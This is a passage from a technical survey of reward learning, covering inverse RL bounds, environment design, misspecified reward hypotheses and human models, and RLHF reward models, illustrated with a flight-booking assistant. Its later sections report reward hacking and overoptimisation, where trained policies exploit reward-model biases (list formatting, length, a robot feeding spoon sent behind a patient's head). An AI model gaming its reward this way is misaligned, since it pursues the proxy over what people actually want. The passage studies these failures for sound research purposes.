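An agent usually cannot choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that carries out a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, such as a reward for parking a car in a narrow space. The person also has preferences that stay the same across tasks, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars, and the agent doesn't know this part of the reward. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates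 what the agent should have done.

The flight menus have the same structure, with price as the known part and b as the hidden part. An agent that chooses its own tasks can search for the hidden reward as the assistant did, by varying only the known part. Amin and colleagues show that O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are then enough, regardless of the number of states.

Their main result covers tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. If there are d hidden weights, each between −1 and 1, their algorithm surprises the person at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) times, no matter how many tasks follow.

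The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid around all the weights that are still possible, and the agent acts as if the weights at its centre were the true ones. When the person corrects the agent, the demonstrated behaviour is better than the agent's by more than ε under the true weights, but no better under the central weights, because the agent chose the best behaviour for those. The true weights must therefore lie on a known side of a cut through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left, which shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))).

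A cut never removes weights very close to the true ones, because they rank the two behaviours the same way. The ellipsoid therefore can't shrink below a certain size, so the surprises must eventually stop. If only b is unknown, the ellipsoid is a range, and each surprise halves it. With ten weights, a surprise may remove as little as 4 per cent of the volume, and the upper bound on the number of surprises is about 1,065 for ε = 0.1.

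In the worst case, any algorithm produces at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. An adversary can test one weight at a time and set the known reward so that the hidden weight is equally likely to favor either decision. Any agent then errs about half the time, and each answer only halves the range of possible values for one weight. This lower bound is roughly a factor of d below the upper bound.

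The agent can stop surprising people without having identified the reward. If the tasks hardly vary, it soon handles them all correctly, even though the remaining candidate reward functions still favour different behaviour on other tasks. The bound also ignores how much harm each surprise does, so a collision counts the same as clumsy parking. The person also has to notice the problem. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the person does not realise it is suboptimal. This seems right for matters of taste, but much less so for damage that shows up later.

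They also adapt the algorithm to people who watch the agent act and then demonstrate a single trajectory. The demonstration has to start from the state in which the agent erred, because a person who started the task afresh might never reach that state and so wouldn't show the agent how to handle it.

### Bounding the total loss

Later work bounds the agent's total regret instead of the number of surprises. In each round, the agent recommends an option from a new set and then sees which one the expert would have chosen. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes a method that keeps track of the set of remaining weights and uses the set's centre of mass to choose a recommendation. Each sizeable error cuts the set's volume by a constant factor, so the total regret over T rounds grows no faster than d ln T.

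Two results from 2026 remove the dependence on T and settle how the total regret grows with d. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, gives a randomised method whose expected total regret is at most a constant times √d, but the method is not guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. A month later, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, achieved the same growth with an efficient deterministic method.

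Their method keeps a current estimate of the weights and corrects it after each choice, taking long steps in unexplored directions and short steps in explored ones. Earlier versions kept a permanent record of explored directions, so they had to shorten their steps very conservatively. The new method discards this record once the estimate has moved far enough away.

If the true weights and the options are all vectors of length at most 1, the total regret stays below 13√d, where d is the number of features. For ten features this limit is about 41, however many choices the learner makes. No learner can guarantee less than √d, or about 3.2 for ten features, because an adversary can make each of the first d rounds depend on a different, unrelated weight that the learner can only guess.

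Sakaue notes about the first of these bounds that mistakes can continue forever even when the total regret is finite. For example, regrets of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. The expert must also reveal a choice in every round, even when the recommendation was right. For the method of Gupta and colleagues, that choice need not be perfect, but it must be at least as good as the recommendation by the expert's own standards.

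### Assisted reward design

In all these methods, tasks arrive on their own and the agent learns from mistakes it has already made. He and Dragan want the designer to find the cases that expose faults in the proxy during development instead. They describe a process in which the designer revises the proxy whenever a new environment happens to expose a fault. In their alternative, assisted reward design, the system infers a posterior from the proxies written so far and proposes the next environment itself. The designer then writes a proxy that works there, and the system updates the posterior.

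The system proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain. Suppose Alice's assistant starts from its posterior of 0.51 for b = 0 and 0.49 for b = 3, with β = 1, and can show her a red-eye and a daytime flight with any price gap. A gap of 1.50 dollars has an expected gain of 0.31 bits, and the gap of 2 dollars on the test menu has 0.30 bits. A gap of 6 dollars has only 0.02 bits, because she would almost certainly want the red-eye under either value of b.

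He and Dragan simplify the calculation in several ways to keep it manageable. The system plans only one environment ahead, considers a random sample of 64 environments at a time, and represents the posterior with 500 sampled rewards. When it scores an environment, it assumes that the designer's next proxy will be the true reward. Each proposal still took four minutes to compute.

They tested the method on a simulated car that must merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, such as speed, steering effort and distance from the other cars. The development set contained about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, and the deployment set about 91,000. For comparison, they also chose environments at random or by difficulty, measured by how close the cars and cones were.

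Experiments with simulated designers started from six different initial environments. Planning with the posterior mean led to significantly lower regret in deployment when the proposed environments were chosen for information gain than when they were random or difficult. With information-gain proposals, it also did better than taking the latest proxy literally. This held both when each proxy had to work in all the environments so far and when it had to work only in the new one.

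They then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds for their own preferred style of driving. With three ways of choosing environments and three random seeds, this gave 36 designs. Nobody had written down a true reward, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, speeding and leaving the road. The rewards designed with information-gain proposals led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged the car's behaviour worse in the proposed scenes than in the scenes chosen for difficulty, which suggests that the proposals exposed more faults. This evidence is early because the study used few people and a simple road.

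The proposed scenes often looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward led to a crash. Choosing scenes by the difficulty measure kept producing similar crowded scenes, which earlier revisions had probably dealt with. In other proposed scenes, the car narrowly missed an obstacle without breaking any of the seven rules, so an engineer who searched only for rule violations would have overlooked those scenes.

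### Choosing where people demonstrate

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environments in which a person demonstrates the task, ranking them by regret instead of information. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret under the posterior over reward functions, then pick the environment where even this policy has the highest expected regret. This rule uses the posterior in place of the training reward, which an adversary that trains a policy for minimax regret has to know.

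For a price gap g between 0 and 3 dollars, the expected regret is 0.49 × (3 − g) if Alice's assistant buys the red-eye and 0.51 × g if it buys the daytime flight. The two are equal at g = 1.47, where the expected regret is 75 cents for either flight. At any other gap, the assistant could buy a flight with lower expected regret, so the regret rule would select this menu for Alice.

Choosing questions by information gain leads to almost the same gap, but the two rules differ on features of little value. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether a reliable Alice would pay 1 cent or 9 cents for an aisle seat. Her answer to a 5-cent offer gives up to one bit of information, but without it the assistant can lose at most 4 cents. An assistant using the regret rule would therefore ask about red-eyes first.

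If the highest expected regret falls to zero, an agent that plans with the posterior mean behaves optimally in every available environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested how close they could come to this in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the system could move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the system had found all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the system never learned of the other two. Mazes with random obstacles did not reveal all the goals either.

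They also used an approximate version on a larger maze and three simulated robots, with changes to the walls, gravity or the robots' bodies. Every method learned from 50 demonstrations. The table gives the average performance in ten environments without demonstrations, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's performance and 100 is the expert's.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's actions |
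|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and for Swimmer. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did about as well, given the margins of error, so the improvement over a single environment seems to come from variety alone. For Swimmer, copying the expert's actions worked best, because the changes hardly affected the copied policy. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the number of training runs grows with the square of the number of rounds.

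Villin and colleagues propose a less demanding method that also comes with a guarantee. It starts with a warm-up, collecting demonstrations from every available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment where demonstrations can reveal the most about the combinations of weights that are still uncertain. Once the warm-up is over, the worst regret in any available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments, so a larger collection lengthens only the warm-up.

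In their simulations, choosing environments made no difference when they all revealed the same things. It helped most when some were redundant and others unusual. With such a set and 100 demonstrations, the worst regret over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 for a version that skips the warm-up and 0.136 for the full method. It was 0.165 for the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, 0.196 for taking the environments in turn, and 0.244 for using a single environment. In a collection of 100 mazes, the version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. However, the guarantee covers only the full method, which needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

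Villin and colleagues' method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard such mazes as useless, and their rule tends to avoid them because nobody can do well or badly there. The two groups make different assumptions about the demonstrator. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who moves completely at random when everything within reach is equally good, so random movement shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. A real person who couldn't reach any goal might stand still, give up or keep trying one wall, and the method would then wrongly infer a preference from this behaviour.

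Larian and colleagues consider a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. Their algorithm lists every constraint on the weights that the training environments could produce. It greedily picks environments until they cover the whole list, then greedily picks the feedback within them. They tested it on two families of 50 grid worlds, holding back ten worlds in each. On the held-back worlds, the learned rewards had no regret in one family and almost none in the other. The same amount of feedback, spread at random, led to higher regret in both.

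On average, the algorithm needed between 4 and 12 environments, depending on the family and the kind of feedback. A designer who knew the exact weights could write them down, so the result is mainly useful for indicating how few environments can be enough. It also shows that untargeted questions can work badly. In the family with lava, random comparisons taught the learner little because the two trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

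### What the designer has to supply

Choosing environments requires being able to produce them and predict how an agent would behave in them. He and Dragan's system solves up to 500 × 64 = 32,000 planning problems for each proposal, which is feasible for a simple car in a fast simulator. Kleine Buening and colleagues can use a simulator whose rules they don't know, but they have to train a new policy for each reward they test in it. A designer could rearrange the furniture around a physical robot, but training thousands of policies in each new arrangement would be impractical.

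The collection also has to contain whatever will matter later. Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in an environment outside the collection has two parts. One part shrinks with more demonstrations, but the other doesn't, because it comes from combinations of weights that no available environment can reveal. For example, if every flight the assistant can show Alice lands at the main airport, her penalty for landing at an outlying one stays unknown.

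He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best if the development set includes every scenario the car will meet. Their development set nearly met this condition, since the deployment scenes only placed the other cars in a narrower band around the merging car. The study therefore can't show how well the method works in kinds of scenes missing from the development set.

Finally, the designer has to recognise bad behaviour when the system presents it. Suppose Alice overlooks that flight D leaves overnight and picks it from the test menu. A method that treats her choices as free of error, such as the greedy rule or the ellipsoid algorithm, then permanently removes every b above 2, including the true value of 3. A posterior with β = 1 only lowers the probability of b = 3 from 0.49 to 0.23, and a few choices on later menus would raise it again unless she makes the same mistake each time.

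## When the true reward is not among the candidates

A posterior can recover from one of Alice's mistakes because it still gives the true reward some probability. If the true reward was never in the hypothesis space, feedback can't add it, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability between the candidates. Most of the probability then ends up on whichever candidate fits the feedback least badly.

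### A feature nobody listed

Suppose Alice doesn't mind flying overnight but dislikes travelling to the airport at night, when no trains run, and would pay 3 dollars to avoid it. All the red-eyes on her earlier menus required travelling there at night, so b = 3 described her choices correctly. The assistant knows only about price, stops and red-eyes.

The assistant now shows Alice five menus like the one with D and E, each with a nonstop red-eye for 4 dollars and a nonstop daytime flight for 6. Four of the red-eyes leave after midnight and require a night-time transfer. The fifth leaves at nine in the evening and requires no night-time transfer. Alice picks the daytime flight four times and the evening red-eye once, and all five choices are right. With β = 1, each choice of a daytime flight is 6.13 times as probable under b = 3 as under b = 0, and the choice of the red-eye is 0.31 times as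 probable. The assistant's probability for b = 3 rises from 0.49 to 0.998.

On the next menu, the two features no longer occur together. Flight G flies by day but leaves so early that Alice has to set out at four in the morning.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Red-eye | Night-time transfer | Cost with a = 5, b = 3 | Alice's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 0 | yes | no | 7 | **4** |
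| G | 5 | 0 | no | yes | **5** | 8 |

The assistant buys G, and the regret is 4 dollars. Under Alice's original proxy, with b = 0, it would have bought F, so her five correct answers made this purchase worse.

Caution wouldn't have helped. Even before the five menus, F could cost up to 7 dollars under the candidate rewards and G at most 5, so an assistant that minimises the highest cost buys G. Minimax regret also picks G, because its highest regret is 1 dollar and F's is 2. Both rules protect Alice only against rewards the assistant has considered.

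More data of the same kind would not help either. Suppose b can take any value, Alice makes mistakes at β = 1, and four in five red-eyes come with a night-time transfer. She then picks the daytime flight about 61 per cent of the time, and the value of b that reproduces this share is 2.44. After 100 menus the estimate will typically be within 0.2 of that value, and after 10,000 within 0.02. But the right penalty is 3 for red-eyes with a night-time transfer and 0 for those without.

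In simulations by Mindermann and colleagues, the system was again confident but wrong when the true reward was quadratic and all the candidates were plain weighted sums. A system that stops asking questions when the expected information gain is small would have stopped there. Allowing quadratic candidates solved the problem, but the researchers already knew that quadratic terms were missing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that if the robot in Lavaland saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no reward in its hypothesis space would represent the true one well. In a simplified version, grass is pure green, lava is pure red and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. In any weighted sum of the colours, the target's reward equals lava's plus grass's. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every candidate that fits these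 two values gives lava a higher reward than the target, so a robot that plans for the worst of them still drives into the lava.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Inference can fail even when the hypothesis space contains the true reward, because it also relies on a model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how wrong the inferred reward can be when this model is slightly inaccurate. They assume unlimited data, so the learner sees the person's complete policy and finds a reward that would produce it under the assumed model.

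To compare the inferred reward with the true one, differences due to potential shaping and redistribution over successor states are first removed. Both rewards are then scaled to length 1, and the distance between them is halved. A result of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. At 0.5, the angle between the scaled rewards is 60 degrees.

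| What the assumed model gets slightly wrong | Best possible guarantee on the distance |
|---|---|
| The policy itself, by any small amount | 1, which is no guarantee |
| The discount factor | No better than 0.5 |
| The transition rules | No better than 0.5 |
| Only the rationality parameter β | 0 |

The first result holds for every model in which a small change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly, including the Boltzmann model. Suppose two flights are identical except that one is a red-eye. With β = 1, someone who would pay a cent to avoid the red-eye picks it 49.75 per cent of the time, compared with 50.25 per cent for someone who would pay a cent to take it. A tiny error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. That mistake hardly matters when the preference is worth a cent, but a person who would pay 5 dollars and chooses with β = 0.002 produces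 the same frequencies.

Potential shaping no longer cancels if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor. In the earlier detour example, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 makes the detour worth 1 more, or 1,000 more if both changes to the reward are a thousand times larger. A learner that assumes 0.9 has no evidence against adding such terms to the reward. Assuming the wrong transition rules causes the same problem through redistribution.

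An error in β is harmless here because β multiplies the whole reward, so a wrong value only changes the scale. The error matters if the designer has fixed the scale in some other way, as Alice's assistant does by setting the weight on price to 1. If her true β is 1 and b is 3, the odds that she chooses a daytime flight costing 2 dollars more than the red-eye are e¹. An assistant that assumes β = 2 would infer b = 2.5 from these odds, and would then wrongly buy her a red-eye to save 2.70 dollars.

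Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the hypothesis space might avoid some of these failures, because these failures depend on rewards with large shaping or redistribution terms. They add that the restricted space must still contain the true reward. A designer who restricts the space to exclude badly wrong rewards that fit the data therefore risks excluding the true reward as well.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* also proves a more hopeful result, that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. They also object that it measures error by the plain distance between reward functions, because two rewards can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite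 order.

Experiments suggest that a roughly correct model of a person's irrationality is often good enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested reward inference on random environments and a driving task. Inference was much less accurate when the system assumed Boltzmann choices but the person was irrational in some other way, such as looking only a few steps ahead. When the system assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength, the results were in many cases much better than with the Boltzmann model.

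A system could also learn how people choose, but not from the same behaviour it uses to infer their rewards. Alice's choices would look the same if she wanted the opposite and always chose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations doesn't generally resolve this. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues therefore train on behaviour for which the reward is already known. One network condenses several trajectories into a summary of the task, and a second uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. With enough data, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, even if people choose badly or only gesture at what they want, as long as they behave the same way after training. Someone must also supply the known rewards, and if none of the training tasks penalised a night-time transfer, the network would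 have no examples from which to learn that people may dislike one.

### Detecting input that no candidate explains

The methods so far look for the right candidate without checking that there is one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use β to check this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. If one of the candidates captures what the person cares about, the person's behaviour should look nearly optimal under it. If the behaviour looks random under every candidate, the candidates probably leave out something the person cares about.

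Instead of fixing β in advance, the robot infers it together with the weights:

P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(w, β) × exp(−β w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w, β).

Here w·φ(ξ) is the cost of the demonstrated trajectory ξ, and Z sums the same exponential over a sample of 1,500 other trajectories. Doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 to make values of β comparable. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights, the robot raises a flag. It can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on.

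In the paper's examples, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot has features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, the posterior peaked at the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less exact demonstration gave the same weights with a lower β. Another perfect demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which the robot had no feature for. The posterior then spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

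The researchers also collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a real arm. The robot did have a feature for avoiding the laptop, and a single good demonstration of this behavior led to the right weights with a high β. All the demonstrations together led to the same weights with a slightly lower β, because some people had been less careful.

People may also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves, and it then has to respond in real time. For this case, Bobu and colleagues compare the push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

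β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Take k = 7 and λ = 1. If a person pushes with a strength of 5 where 4.5 would have been enough, β is 0.74. If a strength of 1 would have been enough, β is only 0.15, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else. The robot then makes a smaller update to its weights, or none. In one example, a person twisted the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot had only a feature for distance from the table. With a fixed β, it changed its weight on the table and began to oscillate. With the estimated β, it moved smoothly and changed that weight much less, though it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright.

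Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, especially when its hypothesis space is large enough to explain almost any single input. This happens with Alice's five menus. With b = 3, four of her choices look right and one looks like a mistake. The best-fitting β is ln 4, or about 1.39, because at that value she would pick the better flight 80 per cent of the time. The assistant had assumed β = 1, so Alice seems slightly more reliable than expected and it doesn't flag a problem. If every red-eye had come with a night-time transfer, none of her choices would have looked like a mistake.

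### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot has noticed that something is missing, it still has to find out what. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the person teach it the missing feature directly:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β. If β is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual.
2. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for several feature traces. For each one, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is absent, for example from directly above a laptop outwards.
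3. A small neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
4. The robot adds this feature to its reward with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to set the weight.

A trace contains a lot of information because every earlier position should score higher than every later one. Ten traces of 20 positions each give 1,900 ordered pairs. The method adds another 90 pairs by treating all the starting points as equal to one another, and all the end points as equal to one another.

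Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with six features, including keeping a cup upright and not passing between two objects. An expert recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. The researchers then compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 random positions, many of them far from any trace. They also ran a user study in simulation. The resulting rewards generalised better than rewards learned from full demonstrations and needed less human input.

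However, the network had trouble when it received both the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the hand, because the two were correlated in the traces. The researchers therefore trained it on only one or the other, depending on the feature. This is the same problem as with red-eyes and transfers, but it now affects how the new feature is learned. If Alice taught her assistant about night-time transfers using only flights that leave after midnight, it might learn a second version of the red-eye feature. The method also assumes that the person knows what is missing, and it never starts if β stays above the threshold.

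### Explaining what the robot is unsure about

People sometimes neglect a feature in their demonstrations even though the robot represents it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives every feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ, which measures how carefully the person attended to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product of βᵢ and the feature's reward weight wᵢ, so they can't show whether the person neglected the feature or didn't care about it.

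The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It then identifies which features the person probably neglected by comparing this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either optimises or ignores the feature. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the neglected feature, asks for new demonstrations and gives them more weight for that feature and less for the others.

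In simulation, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that did not account for one of four features, then received up to five more. Whichever feature was missing, the robot learned a better reward by asking about the feature it had identified than by asking about random ones. There was less room for improvement when the missing feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that accounted for the other three features already did well on height.

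The study with people gives weaker support. Twelve participants taught a real robot arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with explanations and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Much of the difference came from the weighting. Without it, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with explanations, and when all three conditions used it, they no longer differed significantly. Explanations didn't significantly reduce the workload. Five participants preferred them, and five preferred watching the robot.

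The explanations in this study always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants beforehand about everything that mattered. The method also needs a starting list of features. Alice's assistant could ask whether she had thought about red-eye flights, but not about a transfer missing from its list. If someone added the transfer to a long list, the language model might remove it as irrelevant before the assistant could ask.

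### Inferring intent with a language model

A language model can also suggest reasons behind the demonstrations, including ones nobody listed. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to apply a learned reward to objects the robot has never seen. The model receives demonstrations alongside ordinary trajectories from the same scenes, such as the shortest path, and describes in words what the person seems to want. For example, a person who packs a paintbrush may want to pack art supplies. When new objects appear, the model identifies which ones serve this purpose. It maps modelling clay to the paintbrush and a toothbrush to a class of irrelevant objects. The robot then scores its plans with the old reward, treating the clay as a paintbrush.

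Amin and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm on four tasks: carrying a mug, clearing objects away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They used more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. They measured how often the reward was higher for the better of two trajectories, using 250 pairs per scene. The method did 20 per cent better than the next best method on the backpack and drawer tasks, and 7 per cent better on the other two. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with the same language model but no inferred intent. The last comparison suggests that stating the intent helps beyond the information about the objects already in the language model. On a real arm, the method also picked out the clay and a phone as the things to pack and store.

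The stated intent is still a guess. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may describe it too broadly or too narrowly. They also note that the system has no calibrated measure of confidence and doesn't abstain when it is unsure. The system also relied on correct written descriptions of every object, which a robot's camera may not provide.

If every red-eye Alice turned down had required a night-time transfer, a language model could reasonably infer that she wants to avoid flying overnight, which leads to flight G, or that she wants to avoid being up at night, which leads to flight F. Her choices fit both explanations equally well, so the model would have to choose between them based on what travellers usually want. It could at least ask Alice which is right, which an assistant that represents only price, stops and red-eyes could not do.

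## Reward models learned from human judgements

A neural network can learn features that nobody has listed. Developers of language models rely on this when they train a reward model to score responses. People, or other language models used in their place, compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring responses, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

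The developers have checked this proxy reward only on the kinds of responses that people compared. Training changes what the language model writes, so the reward model soon scores text unlike those responses. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

### What the comparisons leave open

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

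P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so a model that scores two responses 3 and 1 fits exactly as well as one that scores them 103 and 101. If a developer takes the lower of the two models' scores for each response, that score always comes from the first model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of a model's scores for the two responses, which centres each pair near zero.

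The more serious underdetermination concerns responses unlike the compared ones, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured its extent. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate summaries.

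On held-out data of the same kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They diverged in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n responses and the one with the highest reward score is returned. On the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, at every model size. During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the models' rankings of new summaries agreed less as training continued, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak.

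Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, so reward models that fit the training set all tend to do well on the held-out set too. Held-out accuracy is therefore little help in choosing which reward model to trust once the language model's writing has changed.

### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used simulated robots to show how badly an accurate learned reward can fail. A program that knew the true reward labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories. The researchers fitted a reward to these labels, trained a policy on it and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

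| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so the reward was at fault, not the policy's training. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for moving the spoon further back fitted the comparisons about as well as one for bringing it close to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

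Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when the learned reward depends on something that accompanied the preferred behaviour rather than on what made it preferable. The reward is wrong before the agent trains on it, unlike in goal misgeneralisation.

Removing the features that the true reward did not depend on greatly improved performance. In the reaching task, these were the joint angles and speeds, and performance got worse almost in proportion to how many of them the researchers left in. The researchers knew which features to remove because they knew the true reward. They could not have used validation accuracy to choose, since higher accuracy sometimes came with a worse policy.

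### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of them out. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds. They scored each response by the mean of the five scores, by the lowest score, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

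Their experiment followed a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a much larger reward model replaces the human judge. This 7-billion-parameter model labelled the comparisons and evaluated the results. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and up to about 75 per cent when they were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance.

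Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring heads on one shared network used less compute and performed about as well as three separate models.

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons by real people for the Reddit and assistant tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. In best-of-n selection with the largest reward models, the summary chosen by a single model beat the starting model's summary 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five from separate runs raised it to 90 per cent. Separate runs helped more because models that share a pretraining run also share many of its mistakes. Using more cautious rules instead of the mean made little difference.

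### Errors that every member shares

Even reward models from separate pretraining runs shared some biases. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average of the models' scores, the share of its answers in list form rose to about half, although lists made up only 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. Training on the individual reward models led to much the same changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the biases.

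The same thing can happen with Alice's assistant. Suppose five reward models use only price, stops and red-eyes, and each learns b from a different sample of menus on which most red-eyes require the night-time transfer she dislikes. Their values of b are 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7. On the earlier menu with F, the red-eye without such a transfer, and G, the daytime flight with one, the five models give F costs between 6.2 and 6.7, and all give G a cost of 5. All five therefore rank G first, although Alice prefers F. Cautious methods, such as taking the highest cost or adding a penalty for variance, widen G's lead because the models' costs differ only for F.

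Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can remove. Suppose J reward models make errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Four models cut the variance to a quarter if ρ = 0 and don't reduce it at all if ρ = 1. In general, an ensemble of J models reduces the variance as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. In one of their tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.56 if all the errors have the same variance. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most 1/ρ ≈ 1.8 independent models. The test measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four, so the true number may be somewhat higher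 than 1.5.

They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every model in the ensemble. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if lists really were worth one point more, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Without that evidence, more optimisation gives the shared error more chances to determine which response is chosen. Under their assumptions, the bound on the loss from choosing the best of K responses grows with the square root of log K, so going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by 41 per cent.

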